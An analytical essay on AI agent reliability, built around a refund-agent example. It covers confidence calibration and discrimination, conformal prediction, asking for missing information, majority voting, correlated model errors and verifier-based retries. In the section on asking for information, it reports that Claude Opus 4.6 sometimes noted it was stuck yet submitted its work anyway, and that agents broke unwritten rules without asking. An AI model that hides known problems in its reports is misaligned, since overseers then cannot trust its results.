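According to Zhao, Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. He had seen other researchers fit a more flexible curve to METR's data and get a better match when the failure rate declined. The same kind of curve suggests an even steeper decline for people, with an 80% horizon only about 5% as long as their 50% horizon. A small ratio between the two horizons therefore isn't a weakness unique to AI.

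Zhao objects that the curve can't show how failure rates change within a task, because the tasks differ. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, but the agent's average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The average failure rate seems to decline because the agent's failures on short tasks are mainly on hard ones, while most of the successes that remain at longer lengths are on easy ones.

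Repeated attempts give direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If all these tasks had been equally hard, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. The differences are large enough to change what an 80% horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty separately. Zhao explains that the 80% horizon in that model changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to the average over all tasks.

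A constant failure rate doesn't fully fit the data even if each task has its own rate. Under that assumption, four successes in a row on a two-hour task are as likely as one success on an eight-hour task with the same failure rate per hour. If long and short tasks are equally hard per hour, the 50% horizon for pass^4, where all four attempts must succeed, should be a quarter of the horizon for a single attempt. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the pass^4 horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

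One explanation is that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, though Ord later took the opposite view. Another is that longer tasks are harder from the first step, as in Zhao's experiments. Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of each task can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, evaluators would have to record at fixed points during each task whether the agent was still on track.

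The kind of task can matter as much as its length. Uneven training coverage, missing information or a faulty test would each make some two-hour tasks much harder than others. METR's data don't record what each model's training included, so they can't show whether training coverage is the cause.

The retailer can use its own records to identify the first step that went wrong in each of the 40 unusual requests that fail in a week. If the first mistakes are spread over all eight steps, the agent has a general problem with accuracy, and a shorter process would help. If most of them occur when the agent should notice a second parcel or a store credit, the problem is specific to that step, and the retailer can first test whether the agent is missing context there.

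## Whether an agent can tell that it is likely to fail

To prevent a wrong refund, the agent has to hand the request to a person before issuing the refund. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument is that agents can't reliably tell which unfamiliar tasks they will fail. If they could, the share of those failures that someone catches and corrects (d) would be close to 100%, and gaps in training would hardly limit reliability.

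Suppose the refund agent reports 94% confidence on every request and gets 94.2% of them right. It is almost perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its confidence to choose which requests to hand over, because the figure is the same for a cracked kettle as for a half-lost order paid with store credit. Its discrimination, or ability to rank successes above failures, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Another agent might report 60% on every success and 50% on every failure. That agent is badly calibrated, but the retailer could avoid all its failures by handing over every request below 55%.

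Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If requests marked "73% sure" succeed 35% of the time, the retailer can relabel them "35% sure", but this doesn't improve discrimination because the requests stay in the same order. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that calibration has improved in recent models while discrimination has stagnated.

### What handing over requests saves

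Suppose the agent recognises most unusual requests, and hands over to people 70 of the 100 unusual ones and 45 of the 900 routine ones. If those 115 requests are otherwise typical of their groups, the agent fails on 12 of the 30 unusual requests it keeps (40%) and 17 of the 855 routine ones (2%). Assuming that people get all 115 right, total failures fall from 58 to about 29. The agent would have handled about 86 of the 115 correctly, so about three-quarters of the handovers do not prevent a failure.

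The result worsens as discrimination falls, even though people still receive 115 requests:

| Unusual requests handed over | Routine requests handed over | Failures left | Error rate on requests the agent keeps | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 18 | 2.0% | 0.81 |
| 70 | 45 | 29 | 3.3% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 65 | 37 | 4.1% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 85 | 44 | 5.0% | 0.56 |
| 11.5 (random choice) | 103.5 | 51 | 5.8% | 0.50 |

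Even an agent that flags every unusual request reaches only 0.81, because most unusual requests succeed and some routine ones fail. The number of failures that remain also depends on the assumption that handed-over requests are typical. It could range from none, if the 115 included all 58 failures, to all 58, if the agent would have got every handed-over request right.

Agents can be compared by plotting the error rate on answered requests against the answer rate. Every agent starts with 100% answered and 5.8% wrong, and its answer rate falls as it hands over more requests. For the agent that is always 94% sure, the error rate stays at 5.8%. For the agent in the example, it falls to 3.3% at an answer rate of 88.5%. An agent that recognises every unusual request gets down to 2% at an answer rate of 90%, but its error rate then stops falling unless it can also rank the routine requests by how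 likely it is to fail on them.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask a model for one, before the task, during it or afterwards. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using a second copy of the model that did the work. Before the work began, this copy could read the task and the code but not run anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix, and in one version it was instructed to look for bugs first.

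| Model | Actual success | Average confidence afterwards | Discrimination beforehand | Discrimination afterwards | Discrimination after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and none distinguished its successes from its failures well. The estimates made beforehand were slightly better than ordinary reviews, perhaps because a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. But with only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates beforehand), so the difference could be due to chance.

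Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad fixes. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.30 to 0.01, but it did not change the ranking of the fixes.

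Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All were overconfident, and only four were significantly better at telling which tasks they would complete at the end than after the first step. In a separate experiment, models could accept or decline programming jobs that they had a 50% chance of being able to do. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. Both models' decisions made sense given their stated probabilities, so the poor estimates were the main problem.

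On single-step programming tasks, successive Claude models became less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Neither study separated familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, so they don't show how much less accurate a model's confidence is on tasks that its training covered poorly. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, since the model has fewer similar successes and failures to learn from, and scoring that rewards guessing does little to encourage expressions of doubt.

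### Training agents to predict their results

Developers can reward an agent directly for stating accurate confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence at every step of household tasks in ALFWorld. The reward for each step was based on the Brier score, which compared the stated confidence with whether the whole attempt succeeded. Over the first three steps, discrimination (how well confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones) rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among the tenth of these early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

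Calibration error fell much more, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but mostly because the model learned its low average success rate. A constant guess at the average success rate, like the refund agent's 94%, would score just as well on that measure.

The model learned which tasks it tended to fail, but little about which attempts at a task would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training did not significantly change how well the model could tell them apart. Training helped somewhat in the first steps of TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The escalation example assumes roughly the same limited ability, since the agent there recognises a kind of request but not the particular requests it will get wrong.

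Some signals of failure are also less useful than they appear. On recorded runs from three environments, training improved how well confidence scores separated failed runs from successful ones, raising discrimination from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But the step number and the length of the model's output, without any confidence score, achieved 0.79 to 0.86. Long runs usually fail, but by the time a run is long, it may be too late for a person to rescue much of the work. All the test tasks also came from the environments used in training, so the gains may not carry over to a new one.

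### Repeated runs and signals inside the model

Another method is to run the agent several times and check how often the results match. The retailer could have it process a request five times on a copy of the shop's systems. If four runs refund $40 and one refunds $80, the confidence in $40 is 80%. This catches errors that occur in only some runs, but if the model has learned the wrong rule, all five runs may produce the same wrong refund. This is especially likely when an unfamiliar task resembles a familiar one with a different answer. Agreement between different models can also mislead. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models' advance predictions of success or failure agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

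Signals from inside the model don't require repeated runs. One is token entropy, which is low when the model gives almost all the probability to a single next token and high when it spreads it over many. Before training, entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three of Hathidara's environments. Training then cut average entropy about sixfold, and entropy's discrimination fell to 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, which is worse than guessing. The retailer would therefore need to retest such a signal whenever the model changes.

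A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a run will succeed. Developers train it on activity recorded at each action in past runs, some successful and some failed, then apply it to new runs. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, report that probes predicted success better than signals in the models' output across three benchmarks and three families of small models.

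A probe can learn only from the failures in its training data, so it could easily miss a new kind of failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), however, describes a predictor that uses features of the whole run, such as entropy in the early steps, and reports that it worked on new tasks and domains without retraining. But customers of commercial models often don't have access to these signals.

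### Detecting unusual requests

A detector can measure how unusual a request is instead of relying on the agent's confidence. It converts each request into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar texts placed close together, and measures the distance to the nearest past requests. The retailer could hand over to a person any request whose distance is greater than that of 95% of past requests.

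In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that choose from a list of options, such as identifying what a bank's customer wants. On unfamiliar data, distance from the training data alone ranked errors almost at random (discrimination was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger). Some unusual inputs were easy, while some questions that looked ordinary got confident wrong answers. Similarly, a complaint in verse about a cracked kettle would look very unusual but need only a standard refund, while a gift return would look routine even if a new rule applied to it.

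Detectors are more useful for noticing that the mix of work has changed. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model had recently made each choice with how often it usually did. This detected 95–99% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one, which detectors based on confidence and distance missed. The retailer could use this method to notice a surge in gift returns after Christmas, but not to identify which returns the agent will get wrong.

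### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's probabilities into a guarantee. For the refund agent, with 999 past requests whose correct actions the retailer knows, it would work as follows:

1. Give each request a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct action.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold q. In general, for n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, use the (n + 1)(1 − α)th smallest, rounded up.
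3. For a new request, list every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. Let the agent act if the list contains exactly one action, and otherwise hand the request over.

If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list includes the correct action. The formal assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists.

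Unfamiliar work breaks this assumption, and a change in the workflow can too, even if the requests stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that lists built to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the model could read other agents' unanimous wrong answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and reports that this improved coverage on questions from other fields. But that method needs some similar past cases.

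Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all requests, which isn't quite what the retailer needs. If one request in ten is unusual, the lists can include the right action for 94% of routine requests but only 54% of unusual ones and still average 90%. The misses can also be concentrated among requests where the list has a single action and the agent acts alone. If those make up 60% of requests and include all the misses, one in six of the actions the agent takes alone is wrong.

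Saeed and colleagues compared conformal prediction with thresholds chosen to keep the error rate among answered cases below 10%. They fitted a separate risk score to the model's past errors, using signals such as the gap between its two most likely answers. They then used other labelled cases to calculate a statistical upper limit on each threshold's error rate, and kept the threshold only if that limit was below 10%. The results below are averages across nine unfamiliar test sets, with three runs of each.

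| Model and method | Answer rate | Error rate on answered cases | Tests with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, conformal prediction | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| 0.6B, learned risk score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 4B, conformal prediction | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| 4B, learned risk score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

Using the learned score kept errors much lower, but the models answered fewer cases and still missed the target in some tests. Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change absent from the calibration data. On two of the unfamiliar sets, 30–60% of even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong, so a stricter threshold would hardly have helped. These results come from small models making single choices, and a frontier agent's confidence may be more reliable.

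### Knowing when to stop

Failure should be easier to foresee when the agent lacks a tool it needs. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 tasks by removing the tools that every successful run of the original task had used. People checked a sample and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. Nine models then judged whether each task was feasible before starting it.

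On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate of any model, while the worst model went ahead with 73.9%. Customer service tasks from τ-bench were harder to judge. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 35.5% of those and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 99.1%. Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that refused every task would score 0%, the best possible result, so this measure has to be read together with success on feasible tasks.

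Agents may also notice a problem and not act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stopped using a source after judging that it kept returning nothing useful. The retailer may therefore do better if the harness forces a handover, for instance after three failed lookups, than if the agent decides when to hand over.

### Asking for missing information

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it and then finish the job itself. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested how well agents do this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them vague, and gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated colleague. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when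 they had to decide what to ask.

Many gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The retailer's agent would also need to be able to hand over a request partway through, for example after finding a second parcel. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

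Newer models do far better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, as of December 5, 2026, gives these scores, which appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher in this table than in the original study, so it is safest to compare scores only within the table. An agent must find every gap in a task to solve it, so the top scores are strong evidence that current agents can recognise much of what they haven't been told. But the standard prompt tells agents that a colleague is available and that they should ask, and the scores don't measure how many needless questions they asked.

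Training may explain part of the improvement. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Recognising a gap therefore seems to be partly a general skill that developers can teach without covering every task in which gaps occur.

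The harness also affects how agents ask questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same benchmark. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks within three attempts, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Adding detailed instructions on asking questions and a new tool for asking them raised these figures to 53% and 15%. Scale Labs lists 41.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a simpler harness, so the low scores in Claude Code probably don't reflect the model's abilities alone.

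Agents are much less likely to ask for missing information when they can finish the task without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in all. It made the goal, context or rules of each task unclear, or left them out.

| Information | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
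| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Judging by Huang and colleagues' estimates of how much answers would have helped, agents asked a question in about 30% of runs with a missing goal, but only 4–5% of runs with missing rules. Every run that finished a task with missing rules broke one of them, so agreement between repeated runs would have given no warning. The test is harsh, because an agent can't be expected to guess every unwritten rule. But a refund agent would face the same problem if nobody had told it that gift refunds go to store credit. Nothing would stop it from refunding the buyer's card instead.

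Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it covers every unfamiliar task. When a missing fact or tool blocks the work, the best agents of late 2026 often recognise the problem and ask. The premise is better supported for tasks that an agent can finish without getting stuck but still get wrong. On those tasks, stated confidence has been a poor predictor of failure, and most other signals depend on similar past cases. None of these experiments measured how well the newest frontier agents predict such failures. The retailer can check its own agent by collecting confidence scores on past unusual requests and calculating discrimination for those requests alone. Good discrimination across all requests may only show that the agent can tell unusual requests from routine ones.

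## Checks, retries and voting

An agent that can't tell when it is wrong could still be dependable if something else corrects its mistakes. The retailer could run the agent several times and take a vote, or have a second model or an ordinary program check each refund and send bad ones back for another attempt. Premise 4 of the ceiling argument is that such measures can't repair errors they don't detect.

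### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose the retailer runs each request three times on a copy of its systems and pays the refund that at least two runs agree on. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, and wrong runs all propose the same refund, the vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three runs are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

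| Kind of request | One run | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 99.9% |
| Unusual | 60% | 65% |
| Usually wrong | 40% | 35% |

Voting would cut the refund agent's weekly failures from 58 to about 36. It would remove 17 of the 18 failures on routine requests, but only 5 of the 40 on unusual ones. Voting increases failures on requests that the agent usually gets wrong.

Even those five are optimistic, because the calculation gives every unusual request the same 60% chance of success. If the agent always gets 60 of them right and the other 40 wrong, voting gains nothing. If it succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the other half, the average is still 60%, but voting lowers it to 59.4%. More runs don't help with the harder half. With 101 runs, voting gets a request right about 98% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of success, but only about 2%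 of the time if each run has a 40% chance.

GPT-5.5's results on the airline tasks suggest how small the gain can be in practice. If its score came from three runs per task, as seems likely, counting a task as solved when at least two runs solved it would give either 73% or 81%, compared with 79.5% for a single run. (Which of the two it is depends on whether the model failed two tasks every time or three.)

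How well voting works depends largely on whether the voters make the same mistakes. The correct refund can win the vote even if an agent gets it right only 40% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread over many different amounts.

### Shared bugs in independently written programs

Engineers faced this question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. This method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

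Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

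About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested whether the angle between them was 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, and students at both universities made the same mistakes on them. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

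*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

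Voting still cut the average number of failures substantially, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one failure. The gain was also very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the remaining third must have averaged about 415 failures, slightly more than a single program. In each of those groups, at least two programs probably shared a bug and outvoted the third.

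### Shared errors between language models

Language models often make the same mistakes too, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

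Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key looks like an error that all the good models share. But a tempting mistake harms a vote as much as any other shared mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The weaker models in the group may explain part of that shortfall.

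A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to families of related models, gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for nine models that judged the same items, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 (1/ρ). All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

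Repeated runs of one model can share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found that a model's repeated estimates scattered independently around a wrong value. Other models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. Averaging the estimates removes the scatter but not the shared error.

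Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that if β is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on the same 17, so β was about 5% (95% interval 3% to 8%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together.

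The retailer can get more from several runs by changing how many must agree before it acts. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They found that adjusting the number of votes needed for approval to the cost of each kind of mistake led to smaller losses than a simple majority. The retailer might pay only when all three runs agree. If each run on an unusual request had an independent 60% chance of being right, all three would be right on 22% of requests and wrong on 6%, compared with 35% wrong under a majority vote, but staff would have to handle the remaining 72%. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, shared errors also keep the error rate of majority voting above a minimum, however many voters take part.

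### Retrying until a check accepts the result

A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether a result is correct. Suppose the harness runs the agent again each time the verifier rejects a refund, and stops at the first one it accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

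- the refund is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt
- the refund is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f
- the verifier rejects the refund, and the harness starts again.

Rejected attempts don't affect the final answer, so the chance that the accepted refund is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table uses a verifier that accepts 95% of right refunds and 20% of wrong ones.

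| Success per attempt | Success after retries | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.6% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 35% | 3.6 |

This is much better than voting. Weekly failures would fall from 58 to about 16, 12 of them on unusual requests. The verifier would repair about 69% of the failures on unusual requests, so d = 0.69 in the ceiling formula. But for the agent to succeed on 98% of unusual requests, as it does on routine ones, the verifier could accept no more than about 3% of wrong refunds.

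The formula gives the same result for the first accepted attempt as for the hundredth. Retrying produces more accepted refunds but doesn't make each one more likely to be right.

When some requests fail every time, retrying can do harm. Suppose the agent always gets 60 of the 100 unusual requests right and always gets the other 40 wrong. The harness hands a request to a person if the verifier has rejected every attempt, and the verifier judges each attempt without regard to earlier ones.

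| Attempts allowed | Wrong refunds paid | Requests handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 35 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| No limit | 40 | 0 |

If the agent can retry without limit, all 40 wrong refunds eventually get past the verifier. The retailer would do better to treat the first or second rejection as a warning and pass the case to a person.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect in simple programming tasks. Models retried until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether the program was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving harder tasks on which wrong programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests.

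Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited retries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. These models are now very old, and the best limit varied a lot between them, but the formula applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work.

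### Models that check other models

A language model can check things that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a refund fits the wording of the policy. But f has to be measured on the mistakes this agent makes. If the agent and the verifier have similar blind spots, the verifier will be worst at catching those mistakes.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

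Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose that each unusual request has one tempting wrong refund. The agent proposes it on 40% of requests, and the verifier would accept it on 20%. If their errors are independent, the agent proposes the wrong refund and the verifier accepts it on 8% of requests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, this happens on 13% of requests. The verifier then accepts 32% of the agent's mistakes instead of 20%, and success after retries falls from 88% to about 82%.

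Choosing a verifier from another developer is a common precaution, but it seems to help little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

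These studies used fixed questions and claims, so they don't directly measure t and f for a model that reviews an agent's work. A verifier that can look up the order may do much better than one that only reads the agent's account, especially if the agent never noticed the second parcel. The retailer can estimate both rates by testing the verifier on past refunds that staff have judged and counting the unusual ones separately.

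### Exact checks and partial checks

Some verifiers never accept a wrong result. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so f is zero unless the checker has a bug. The formula then gives 100% for any success rate above zero. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates the conjecture into the formal language, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

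Most checks on office work can verify only part of the job exactly. A program can confirm that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid, that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. If such rules catch half of the wrong refunds that the model-based verifier misses, f falls from 20% to 10% and success on unusual requests rises from 88% to 93%. But the program can't verify a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived.

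An exact check can also enforce the wrong rule. If a retailer started refunding gifts as store credit but its checking program still required every refund to go to the original card, the program would reject every correct gift refund. For gift refunds, t would be zero, and any that passed would be wrong.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much voting can achieve under favourable conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

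At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would have almost no chance of getting every move right. Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, fairly cheap model. Each call received only the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. This kept old mistakes and irrelevant history out of the prompt.

The harness asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

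p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

| Required lead (k) | Chance that one move is right | Chance that all moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 2 | 99.9999% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9999999% | 99.9% |

The team used a lead of three votes and solved the puzzle without error. This took more than three million model calls, since every move needed at least three votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

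The cost stays low only because the steps are small. To vote on a block of moves, the harness needs several answers that match on every move in the block. With 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead, blocks of 100 moves are about 2.7 times as expensive as single moves by the team's formula, and blocks of 1,000 moves are about 23,000 times as expensive.

Even here, errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. The harness reduced this by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. One move still needed 18 votes. In sample responses for that move, the model had read a stack upside down and chosen the same illegal move twice. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the two mistakes counted as votes for different answers.

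The result depends heavily on the method that Meyerson and colleagues supplied in every prompt. The method moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Applying this rule takes care but no insight, so the right move was nearly always the most common answer. The researchers chose it to test execution separately from planning. They also report early experiments in which agents broke multiplication problems into parts themselves and voted on how to split them. The system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

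The refund agent often lacks such a method for unusual requests. If the retailer's list of steps omits the check for a second parcel, the correct answer could win the vote on every listed step and the agent could still refund the wrong amount. If the list includes that check, and each fresh attempt at it has a 61% chance of success, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance to 79%. Voting would not help if the same requests fail at that step every time.

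Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. In the million-step run, voting corrected thousands of random slips without anyone knowing beforehand which answers were wrong. Counting disagreement between votes as detection would make the premise true by definition. The evidence supports a narrower version, that redundancy can't fix a mistake that most runs share and every check misses. Gaps in training are likely to cause many such mistakes, because every run uses the same weights and other models may have learned from similar data.

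### Making a retry safe

The calculations so far assume that a failed attempt has no lasting effect. This holds for a puzzle move that the harness discards, but three live runs of the refund agent could pay the customer three times. The simplest protection is to have each run propose a refund without paying it. The harness then collects the votes or the verifier's decision and makes one payment.

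That single payment can still go wrong if the connection fails. The harness sends the instruction, the payment system pays $40, and the reply gets lost. The harness then has no record of whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the customer may get $80, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

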